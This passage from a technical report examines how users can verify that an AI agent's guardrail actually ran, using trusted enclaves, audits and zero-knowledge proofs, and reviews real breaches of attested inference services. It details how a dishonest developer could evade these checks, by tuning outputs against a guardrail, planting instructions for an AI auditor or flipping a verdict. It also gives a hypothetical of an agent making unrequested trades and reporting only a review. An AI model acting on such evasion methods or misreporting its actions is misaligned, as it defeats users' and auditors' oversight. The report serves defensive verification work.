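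The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in a Nitro enclave, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. It produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed version.

The enclave had no GPU, so it generated only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary server. They expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the more recent GPU tests described earlier suggest it could be far smaller.

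The protocol also lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, by proving that the first is a compressed version of the second. The 7.5-point gap on MMLU is a reason for caution, although differences in settings may explain part of it.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose which one to trust. This strengthens the evidence but makes leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model and the test. An attacker could also still extract the model through its answers to users.

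ALICE does not have GPT-5.1's weights, so it could not use this method with that model. With its own model, it could combine the two kinds of proof. The score would describe the model's average behavior on a test, and the guardrail would check the answer a user receives.

A developer may also want to prove how it made a model. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs operations such as training, fine-tuning and testing on protected hardware and signs hashes of their inputs and outputs. ALICE could prove that it fine-tuned a named open model on a dataset with a certain hash. It could then link this to proof that the resulting model produced a given response, without releasing the dataset or the model.

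Large training sets do not fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where ALICE could replace records after the program had hashed the file. Hashing each record as the program reads it would prevent this. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M therefore multiplies the hashes of the records:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) (mod q)

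where dᵢ is the i-th record and q is a large prime. The product is the same in any order. Because each hash includes the record's position in the dataset, ALICE also cannot swap two records without changing the result.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on Intel TDX with an H100 GPU. Training a small GPT-2 model with the data on disk took 425 minutes instead of 401, and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 262 instead of 258. The relative slowdown was much larger for proving the answer to a single question, which took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the program had to hash the 15-gigabyte model. The time nearly tripled, but the paper reports the overhead as 66% because it divides the extra time by the total. In a session of 50 questions, the program needed to hash the model only once, and the total rose from 227 seconds to 256.

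The hash of a secret dataset has the same weakness as the hash of a secret program. The proof would be valid even if ALICE had fine-tuned a model on its own press releases, so a user would need someone trustworthy who knew which dataset the hash belonged to. PAL\*M can also publish facts computed from the data, such as how often an attribute occurs, which users can interpret without an outside authority.

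### Checking secret code and instructions

Imamura proposes a way to prove that secret code has passed an audit. It uses two public programs, each in a TEE. One compiles the source code S and the other audits it, and each signs its result together with the hash h_S:

build certificate: (h_S, m_B)

audit certificate: (h_S, verdict)

Here m_B is the measurement of the compiled program. When the program later runs and attests to its own measurement, the verifier checks that the attested measurement equals m_B and that both certificates contain the same h_S. If both checks pass, the running program must have come from the source that received the verdict. The full certificates also include the build settings, which must match, and the audit settings, which are public.

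Hugenroth and colleagues had already developed the build step in 2025, and Imamura's prototype covers only the audit. Inside an Intel SGX enclave, it checks the syntax of a Python script and uses Bandit to scan the script for security problems.

The certificate proves that the audit tool gave a certain verdict, so its value depends on that tool. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones, and advises verifiers to specify which audits they require. For a secret tool in ALICE's enclave, the most useful finding would be that the code cannot start other programs or contact the attestation server. A formal proof might establish this where a clean Bandit report would not, and the design allows the audit program to check such a proof without revealing it. Even then, a library that the secret tool loads while running could change the tool's behavior without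 changing m_B.

Conventional audit tools can't judge whether a system prompt turns an adviser into a spokesperson. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives such questions to a language model acting as an auditor inside a TEE. The auditor reads the developer's private files and answers the verifier's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks any other output. The verifier's own agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones and draws a conclusion from the answers.

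The number of questions limits how much can leak. Each answer has four possible values and so carries at most two bits, which means that 40 questions reveal at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

This is too little to recover a 256-bit key or several pages of instructions. But a rival might need only one answer to learn a small commercial secret, such as whether ALICE uses a particular data supplier. The limit also applies to each session separately, so ALICE would have to restrict the total across all sessions.

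Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The system checked whether the code implemented the paper and returned "yes" for 18, "partial" for two and "no" for one. When Rowstron supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, it returned "no" for all 21. A coding assistant with full access to the files gave the same verdict as the system for every correct paper.

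The system was less reliable on three broader questions about whether the code was complete, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. The coding assistant disagreed with 11 of the system's 63 verdicts on these questions. In one case the system had judged a project complete although its source files were empty skeletons. Supplying the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but by Rowstron's count it changed 18 of them. Asking whether a prompt is neutral is more like asking these broader questions than like matching code with a paper.

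ALICE could also plant instructions for the auditor in its files, and a system prompt is a natural place to hide them. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, but has both sides sign a record of everything the auditor read, so the attempt leaves evidence. However, only the developer can decrypt the detailed log, so a suspicious user might need a court order to see it.

The tests also did not fully protect privacy, because Rowstron emulated the TEE and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A small model inside the TEE would keep the files private but would probably be a worse judge.

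### A secret guardrail

Jin and colleagues warn that a public guardrail gives a dishonest developer time to prepare. ALICE could test a thousand versions of its stock tip on a copy of the fact-checker and build the secret prompt around those that pass.

Making the guardrail secret does not help if ALICE wrote it, because ALICE would still have a copy. Secrecy would only stop users, rivals and independent researchers from studying it. A private "fact-checker" could approve everything without anyone outside the company knowing.

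Secrecy is more useful when the developer is honest and the users have a reason to cheat. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers an agency that uses AI to help score grant proposals. If applicants knew the model and the scoring rules, they could write for the model instead of improving their research. In Bicakci's design, which has no prototype, the agency keeps both secret but publishes their hashes in a signed list before the evaluation. A TEE then signs a record that ties each score to the proposal, the model and the rules. An auditor can check that the agency used the model and rules it had committed to, although the record does not show that the rules were good.

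A developer could use a similar arrangement for a guardrail:

1. ALICE fixes a private guardrail g, chooses a secret random value s and publishes c = Hash(g, s) in a public log.
2. An auditor examines g, confirms that it matches c and signs a statement about what it blocks and how well.
3. The public wrapper contains c and refuses to start unless the guardrail it receives matches.
4. The user verifies the wrapper's measurement and the auditor's signature.

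If everything works, the user learns that the guardrail that ran on this response is the one the auditor examined. ALICE could not show the auditor a strict guardrail and then run a lax one, or give different users different versions under the same commitment.

The private guardrail is one more secret inside the enclave, and any code in it could take over the wrapper just as a malicious agent could. It should therefore consist only of data, such as rules or model weights, that public code reads. ALICE could also commit to several guardrails, have them all audited and use the one with the most flattering report, though the log would show the other commitments. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if an agency maintains its own list of approved hashes, and prefers an independent custodian. ALICE would have the same conflict of interest in maintaining such a list.

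The arrangement also requires a trusted auditor again, although this one has to examine each version of the guardrail only once. That may be practical for a guardrail that changes twice a year, but probably not for one that changes every week.

Above all, ALICE can still study its own guardrail. To prevent that, a security firm would have to write the guardrail and encrypt it for the enclave, as the auditor does with the test in Attestable Audits. ALICE could not then read the rules, but it could feed trial answers through the enclave and see which ones passed. It could run thousands of trials, far more than the few results a grant applicant can learn from. Secrecy would therefore make evasion slower and more expensive, but would not rule it out.

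Another possibility is to run a public guardrail first and a secret one second, and release an answer only if both approve. The user keeps everything the public guardrail guarantees, because the secret one can only block more answers. The secret guardrail could still do harm if ALICE wrote it, for example by blocking every answer that criticized ALICE stock, so it would be better for an independent firm to write it.

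Jin and colleagues instead want users to insist on public guardrails that researchers have tested and the community regards as best practice. This seems the better default when the developer is the main suspect, because publication also lets honest researchers find the weaknesses that ALICE would look for.

The table compares what each arrangement reveals, assuming the protected hardware works. Rivals can usually pose as users, so they learn at least as much as users do.

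| Arrangement | Users | Auditors | Cloud host | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public guardrail, secret prompt | The whole guardrail; nothing about the prompt | The same as users | Nothing readable, but the outside model's provider sees the prompt | The whole guardrail |
| Secret code isolated by Omega | A hash of the code | The same as users, unless the developer shows them more | Nothing readable | A hash of the code |
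| Attestable Audits | The model's hash and test score | The score, but not the weights | Nothing readable | The hash and score, from the public log |
| PAL\*M | Hashes of the model and data, and any published statistics | The same, plus whatever they know about the data behind a hash | Data files on its disk, unless the developer encrypts them | The same as users |
| Imamura's attestable audit | The code's hash, the audit settings and the verdict | The same as users, because a program does the audit | Nothing readable | The same as users |
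| Agentic Witnessing | Up to 80 bits per session | The AI auditor reads the files; people see only its answers | Nothing readable, but an outside model's provider sees what the auditor reads | Nothing, unless the developer lets them ask questions |
| Committed secret guardrail | The commitment and the auditor's statement | The whole guardrail | Nothing readable | The commitment and the auditor's statement |

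## Using zero-knowledge proofs instead of trusted hardware

The arrangements for keeping ALICE's agent secret all depend on protected hardware, so the user has to trust a company such as AWS, Intel or AMD. With a zero-knowledge proof, ALICE could run its guardrail on any computer and prove the verdict mathematically. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues wrote that this would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and in September Ansari estimated that such proofs for frontier models were about five to ten years away. Two months later, Anthropic published a prototype that proves outputs of a 400-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. The prototype is still far too slow to prove everything an agent does, but proving a guardrail's verdict takes much less computation.

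### From a safety model to equations

Suppose ALICE's guardrail is Llama Guard, which reads a text and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual way to prove the output of a model whose weights are secret. For ALICE, it would go like this:

1. ALICE publishes a commitment to the model's weights, W.
2. The proof software turns the model's computation into a fixed set of equations, called a circuit. The user needs to know the model's architecture for this, but not its weights.
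3. ALICE runs the model on a text t and gets a verdict v. It then uses the weights and all the intermediate results to produce a proof.
4. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the text and the verdict.

A valid proof shows that ALICE knows weights W and a random value s for which

com = Commit(W, s) and v = G(W, t)

where com is the published commitment and G is the model's computation.

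Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition, which translate directly into equations. Other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, use a public table of inputs and outputs. ALICE proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, warns that an equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the numbers themselves. If the prime were 7, for example, 9 would leave a remainder of 2, so ALICE could pass off a danger score of 9 as a 2. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves limits on every value to prevent this.

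### Checking a long sum with a few numbers

The user should not have to repeat billions of multiplications. Many systems, including Sable, avoid this with the sumcheck protocol, which lets someone check an enormous sum without adding it up. A small example shows how it works. Let

h(x₁, x₂) = 2 + 3x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂

and suppose ALICE claims that the values of h add up to 20 when x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The four values are 2, 3, 5 and 10, so the claim is true.

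1. ALICE sends q₁(z) = h(z, 0) + h(z, 1) = 5 + 10z. The user checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 5 + 15 = 20.
2. The user picks a random number, say 7, and computes q₁(7) = 75. ALICE sends q₂(z) = h(7, z) = 23 + 29z, and the user checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 23 + 52 = 75.
3. The user picks another random number, say 4, and computes q₂(4) = 139. This must equal h(7, 4), which it does.

If ALICE had claimed a total of 21, it would have had to send a false q₁, because the true one gives 20. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly have the wrong value at the user's random number. ALICE would then need a false q₂ to match, and the last check would expose it. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds.

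In a real proof, h depends on the model's weights, so the user can't compute the final value. ALICE supplies it, along with evidence that the value agrees with the commitment. The software also replaces the user's random numbers with hashes of everything ALICE has sent so far. This turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later. ALICE can retry as often as it likes, so designers have to make the odds of a forgery passing by chance extremely small.

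### What the user still has to trust

A sound proof system protects the user by giving a dishonest prover only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. If the system is also zero-knowledge, the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, which protects the developer.

Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Solberg puts the chance of a false statement surviving any one round at 2⁻¹⁰³, under a standard assumption about hash functions. But each proof reveals a little about the computation, and secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. This would not matter for Llama Guard, since anyone can download its weights. The lack of zero knowledge is still a problem if the guardrail's input includes private information, such as ALICE's system prompt.

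Public weights also make the commitment easier to check. Sable's commitment is a plain hash that anyone can recompute from the published weights, much like the reference value for an enclave. Anthropic's system uses a commitment that hides the weights, so ALICE would need another way to show that the committed model was Llama Guard. Otherwise, ALICE could commit to a model that labels everything safe and still produce valid proofs of its verdicts. If the guardrail were secret, an auditor would have to vouch for the commitment, as for a secret guardrail in an enclave.

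The user therefore has to trust the hash functions, the program that checks the proof, and whoever connects the commitment to the declared guardrail, but not the program that produces the proof. However ALICE alters that program, the checking program will reject proofs of false statements, provided the proof system is sound and the checking program is correct.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the prototype, FlashProve. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the model, about 16 billion parameters. The amount of computation FlashProve needs depends on the size of that part.

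Before serving any requests, the developer commits to the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The prover needs one H100 GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. Checking it requires no GPU and takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

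One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, but only when it batches many requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests takes 221 to 226 seconds. A request proved on its own runs at 17.41 tokens a second, so 1,024 tokens would take about 59 seconds.

Proving uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which is a large improvement on earlier work. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

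Anthropic describes such proofs as showing that a committed model produced each response. Solberg describes a narrower check in FlashProve. By default, each proof covers one output token, checking that it is the model's most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Most of the tokens counted in the 110-per-second figure are therefore input. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser test than whether each was the most likely choice.

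FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Someone could cut a reply short, and the shortened reply would still pass. Sable checks every generated token, the stopping rule and random sampling, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are several times larger than FlashProve's and aren't zero-knowledge.

Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The slow verifier agreed with the faster C++ verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might still differ, and Anthropic does not promise that they match. The prover is not formally verified, so a bug in it could leak the weights, but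 it could not make the Lean verifier accept a false statement.

### Why a guardrail is easier to prove than an agent

Producing a proof requires the model's weights, which ALICE can get for Llama Guard but not for GPT-5.1. Llama Guard is also only half the size of the part of Maverick that processes each token.

FlashProve's restriction to one output token also matters much less for a guardrail. Llama Guard's verdict is a single word, followed by a category code if the text is unsafe, and a safety check should use the model's most likely answer instead of a randomly sampled one. The 1,024-token limit is more of a problem, because the input has to contain the safety rules as well as the text, so a long conversation would not fit.

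Proofs for smaller models don't need a data-center GPU. In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) ran their proof system on a MacBook Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory. For nanoGPT, a toy language model with about 250,000 parameters, proving took 14 seconds and checking took half a second. An older system, ezkl, reportedly took 237 seconds for the same proof, plus more than 400 seconds of preparation. For GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, Jolt Atlas took about 38 seconds.

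Benno and colleagues list guardrails for agents that buy things as one use of the system and mention practical times for classification in their abstract, but they benchmark only these two text generators. A classifier of GPT-2's size does much the same computation, so 38 seconds may be a fair estimate for a short text. It is a poor basis for estimating the time for larger guardrails, because GPT-2 has 500 times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took less than three times as long, and they do not state in the benchmarks how many tokens each proof covered.

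Other systems are much slower on this size of model. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, an earlier system, on a server with 192 processor cores. Proving GPT-2's computation on 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, while the computation itself took less than a tenth of a second. Their method proves groups of the model's layers in parallel, which made proving up to 4.83 times faster. Also splitting the input text increased the speedup to as much as 6.84 times.

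### An estimate for an eight-billion-parameter guardrail

None of these systems has published a time for Llama Guard, but FlashProve's speed gives a rough estimate. At full batches, its cost per parameter and token is

1 s ÷ (111.23 × 16.15 billion) ≈ 0.56 × 10⁻¹² s

Sable's figures for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, on a different GPU, work out to between 0.48 and 0.76 in the same units, so the rate seems plausible for a model that is not a mixture of experts. A 1,024-token check with an eight-billion-parameter guardrail would then take

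8 × 10⁹ × 1,024 × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² s ≈ 4.6 s

of GPU time. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is about 0.4 cents. Scaling down Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens with the larger model gives the same answer. This is roughly 200 times what OpenRouter charges to run Llama Guard on a text of that length, but it may be a small expense for a company that sells financial advice. At a thousand checks a day, ALICE would spend about $115 a month, slightly less than the enclave server in Jin and colleagues' tests. The bill would double if ALICE also proved the check on each question, and rise further if it proved the checks on tool calls.

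The delay is a bigger problem than the price. The 4.6 seconds per check assumes that the GPU proves 24 checks together, and the whole batch would take nearly two minutes. For a single check, halving FlashProve's time for one Maverick request gives an estimate of about 30 seconds. The actual time could be shorter because an eight-billion-parameter model fits on the GPU, whereas FlashProve has to keep fetching Maverick's weights from main memory. The user's computer might then need up to 20 seconds to verify the proof.

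ALICE could send an answer as soon as the guardrail approves it and send the proof a few minutes later. That would work for someone who plans to think overnight before moving their savings, but not for an agent that trades shares, unless the agent holds each trade until the proof arrives.

Both the price and the delay depend on recent progress. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint for a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, but doesn't describe the experiment. At that rate, a 1,024-token check would take about 43 hours. Companies now see a market for faster proofs, and one of them, Attestable, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026.

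Loki, the fact-checker, would be harder to prove than Llama Guard, because ALICE would also need separate evidence that the search results were genuine.

### Exact arithmetic

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, but rounding differs between machines, so FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only integers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers do not serve this version. When the two versions produce different outputs, an honest provider cannot produce a proof, and the failure can reveal something about the hidden computation.

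ALICE could avoid this problem by using the integer version as its guardrail. It would have to name that version in its declaration and test it again, because the conversion can change verdicts. FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's differed at 13.7% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B. The effect on whole tasks may be smaller, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But these tests did not measure how well a model recognizes dangerous text.

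An exact integer guardrail should always give the same verdict on the same text, so a user who has the public weights, the text and suitable hardware can also repeat the check and get a conclusive answer. In Solberg's tests, proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra computation when the user can't run the model, or when the weights or part of the text must stay secret.

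### Why spot checks are risky for a guardrail

Proving only random parts of the computation also saves time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to a record of the computation and opens randomly chosen paths through it. This reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds on models including Llama-2-7B. Song's system also checks samples, and the model runs in floating point as usual.

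These methods work best against a provider that cheats to save money, because using a cheaper model affects most of the computation. ALICE has a different motive, and could run the full computation but alter one late step so that "unsafe" becomes "safe". With Song's default settings, each of three groups of checks draws 105 samples. If the altered step made up 0.1% of the computation in its group, the samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and ALICE could try again after a failure.

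Song excludes small tampering of this kind from the system's guarantee. The default thresholds allow a provider to replace just under half of the words in every response. That tolerance may be acceptable for detecting a switch to a cheaper model, but changing one word can reverse financial advice. ALICE should therefore prove the whole computation of a guardrail's verdict.

### Tool calls outside the proof

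Even a complete proof covers only the text that ALICE gives the guardrail. Suppose a user asks ALICE's assistant to review their portfolio. The assistant sells the user's shares, buys ALICE stock and writes, "I have reviewed your portfolio." Llama Guard approves the sentence, and ALICE produces a valid proof that it did, but no guardrail checked the trades.

ALICE could also prove a verdict for each tool call, but without a measured wrapper to handle the traffic, nothing would show that the proofs covered every call.

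zkAgent (2026) addresses part of this problem by proving whole agent runs instead of single model outputs. If the proof covered both the agent and the guardrail, it could show that every tool call in the run went through a check. For ALICE, this would require OpenAI's cooperation, because GPT-5.1 chooses the agent's actions. Outside information would still need its own evidence. Song, whose system can also cover tool calls, does not try to prove that the results of outside tools are true.

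ALICE could also act outside the proven run. Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof knows all the secrets that go into it, including the password to the user's trading account. ALICE could therefore prove a harmless run and separately use the password to buy its own stock. An enclave, by contrast, can generate a key that ALICE never sees. If the broker accepts only orders signed with that key, every order has to come from the enclave.

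Without an enclave, the service that carries out the actions can require a proof for each one. ERC-8354 (July 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers proofs that an action passed a secret policy. On Ethereum, a program called a smart contract can hold money and release it only under fixed conditions. If the contract required such a proof for every payment, ALICE could not get around the policy by leaving an action out of its records.

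A secret policy makes sense when the user writes it. A user might limit the agent to $500 a day without letting other traders see the limit. If ALICE writes the policy, the user again needs an auditor who has read it. A spending limit should also take far less computation to prove than a language model's verdict. However, Benno and colleagues describe checking Jolt Atlas proofs on Ethereum as challenging, and a 19-megabyte FlashProve proof would be even less practical there.

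### Choosing or combining the two methods

The table compares proof-of-guardrail in an enclave with a zero-knowledge proof of a guardrail model's verdict. The zero-knowledge figures come from FlashProve, except for the estimates.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What a valid proof covers | The traffic that the wrapper handles | One verdict on one text |
| Extra computing | 25–38% more time | 70–95 times the GPU time |
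| Delay before the proof is ready | About 0.1 seconds | Estimated 5–30 seconds for one check, or nearly two minutes in a batch |
| Size of the proof | 6.5 kilobytes | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 5 milliseconds | 17–21 seconds |
| Who can see the secrets | Nobody outside the enclave, except services it calls | Whoever produces the proof |
| Whom the user trusts | The cloud provider or chip maker, and reviewers of the wrapper | Reviewers of the checking program, and whoever identifies the committed model |

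For ALICE's assistant, the enclave is the better choice today because it is faster and covers tool calls, which can do more damage than text. A zero-knowledge proof is better for a user who does not trust any cloud provider or chip maker and cares mainly about the text of an answer. It could also suit an auditor who can wait for the proof.

The two methods can also work together. If the outside provider that runs Llama Guard returned a zero-knowledge proof with each verdict, the wrapper could check it inside the enclave before releasing the answer. The user would no longer have to trust the provider to run the right model, and would only need to check the small attestation document. But this would probably add most of a minute to each answer, so a protected GPU is more practical for anyone who already trusts the hardware.

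Anthropic describes confidential inference, a way to run models in trusted virtual machines, and suggests that the machine could require a safety classifier's signature before it runs the main model. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the signature, and the main model would then process only requests that the classifier had approved.

ALICE could also use the enclave for every response and zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample. An auditor might pick ten of the day's thousand attested verdicts and ask ALICE to prove them. At the estimated rate, this would take less than a minute of GPU time in a full batch, or about five minutes if ALICE proved them one at a time. If ALICE had found a flaw in the hardware and forged many of the verdicts, it could not prove any forged ones in the sample. The guardrail would have to use exact integer arithmetic so that ALICE could prove every honest verdict.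 If the auditor may see both the weights and the texts, they can skip the proofs and rerun the guardrail.

Developers may also want such proofs for their own protection. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that verifiable inference can protect a developer's model from insider tampering. If one of ALICE's employees secretly replaced the safety model, the next proof would fail verification against the published commitment.

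## How attested AI services have failed in practice

Several companies already sell attested AI, but they use attestation mainly to protect privacy rather than to prove that a guardrail ran. In these services, known as private inference, the user's software checks an attestation document and encrypts the prompt so that only the program inside a protected machine can read it. Attestation also helps these companies support promises of zero data retention, or keeping no copy of what users send.

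Guardrail proofs rely on similar hardware and the same kind of signed measurement, so they can fail in many of the same ways. The main difference is who gains from a failure. A private inference company normally wants its protection to work, because it loses customers when an attacker gets in. A dishonest ALICE would benefit from a flaw in its own wrapper and could take its time looking for one.

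### Phala's developer mode

In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three hosting companies. OpenRouter announced on November 22, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had dropped three providers and no longer listed 125 endpoints as eligible for zero data retention, some only as a precaution.

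Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and has sent none since November 11.

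The developer Steve Phillips had already reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode. In May, Phala's models were already failing the test for backdoors and debugging paths on *Is private inference real yet?*, a public website that rechecks providers' attestations every day.

Engineers need developer modes to look inside a program while they build it. If ALICE could use such a mode on the live wrapper, it could switch off the fact-checker after the platform had measured the program. On AWS Nitro, a verifier can recognize debug mode by its all-zero measurements. On other systems, a development image may have an ordinary-looking hash, so a verifier has to identify the production images and reject the rest.

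Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier incident involving a flaw, found on June 1, in the interface that customers use to manage their protected machines. An attacker used the flaw to add a script to some of those machines, and the script may have read their decrypted settings. A guardrail's measurement therefore has to include every script that runs at start-up. The user also needs a document for each response, because an earlier check would not reveal a script added since.

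### NEAR AI's attested software

NEAR AI, another private inference company, reported a breach on November 9. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and could then run code inside one server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on that server on November 8, including confidential ones. From that server, the attacker reached older systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that were not running in a TEE.

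According to Miller, the breach happened because NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions and a bug in the company's own proxy let an outside request reach one of them. The hardware worked as intended, but NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

A similar flaw in ALICE's wrapper would break the proof, because an attacker could use it to get valid documents for unchecked answers, just as a secret agent that can run commands could. Allowing only prompts as the secret agent would not prevent this, because the attacker would get in through the public program.

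NEAR AI installed a fix on all its servers, but a dishonest developer might keep the flawed version, which would still produce valid documents. The publisher of the reference values therefore has to withdraw the values for versions with known flaws, and the user's software has to check for withdrawals. Proofs issued before the flaw became public would also become less convincing, since ALICE might already have known about it.

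### What the WhatsApp measurement left out

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but features such as message summaries require an AI model to read the text. Meta built a system called Private Processing to run the model on protected AMD and NVIDIA hardware, and hired Trail of Bits to review it before launch. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues from twelve weeks of work, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

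Before launch, Meta completely fixed 16 of the audit's 28 issues and partially fixed four, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and justified each decision in an appendix to the audit report. Meta therefore launched with every high- and medium-severity issue at least partly fixed.

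In two of the issues, the system loaded data without measuring it. One was a configuration file that a malicious Meta employee could have used to make the program load extra code. Meta now restricts what the file can contain. The other was the list of hardware that a virtual machine receives when it starts. A malicious host could have added a fake device to the list and used that device to read the virtual machine's memory, so Meta added a start-up program that checks the list's signatures.

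ALICE could cheat through an unmeasured configuration file. If the wrapper read its safety model's address or its time limit from such a file, ALICE could change either, for example by pointing the wrapper at a model that approves everything. A reviewer of the wrapper should list everything it reads after the platform has measured it. Each item should be either part of the measurement or something the guardrail can safely treat as hostile, like the secret agent's prompt.

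Juraj Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) found a related gap in a gateway that Phala operates for Venice, which resells private inference. The gateway ran a development image and built its code each time it started, partly from files saved earlier, instead of running a finished program that the hardware had measured. If ALICE's wrapper worked this way, the measurement would cover the build instructions but not necessarily the resulting program.

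Trail of Bits also found that WhatsApp's software relied on the security patch level reported by the firmware itself. Compromised firmware could report a false level, so the software now reads the level from a certificate signed by AMD and rejects old versions. A verifier of a guardrail on AMD or Intel hardware needs a similar check. An AWS Nitro attestation document has no field for the patch level, so the user has to rely on AWS to keep its machines up to date.

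Finally, nothing in the attestation reports showed that they were recent. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have kept impersonating it with its old report and stolen keys. Meta responded by adding a random number from the user's connection to each report, but researchers later showed that this does not fully solve the problem.

### Valid attestation of the wrong computation

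Correct measurements do not guarantee that a service did what the user asked. *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, examines six TEE-based AI systems and identifies nine recurring kinds of failure. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives examples in which verification succeeded even though the model was the wrong one, nobody had checked the generation settings, or nothing showed that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation.

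Each of these could affect a guardrail whose safety model runs in protected hardware, so a verifier should make three further checks:

- **The model.** Confirm that the measured program loads only weights with the expected hash. The name "Llama Guard 3" in a signed record is only a label.
- **The settings.** Confirm that the measured program fixes the safety rules given to the model, the maximum length of its input and output, and how it chooses each word. If ALICE could shorten the input limit, Llama Guard might read only the harmless beginning of an answer.
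- **The GPU.** Confirm that the GPU's report contains a fresh value from the protected machine that uses it, and that the machine sends the text to that GPU. Otherwise ALICE could show a report from a genuine GPU that took no part in the check.

An ordinary user would not do these checks by hand. The first two are part of reviewing the wrapper, and the wrapper can do the third before it accepts a verdict.

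Kang also points out that an approved program can return the correct answer while writing the prompt to a log that the host can read. This leak would be a serious failure for private inference, but it would not affect the claim that a guardrail ran, and ALICE can usually read the conversation anyway.

### Connections that reach another machine

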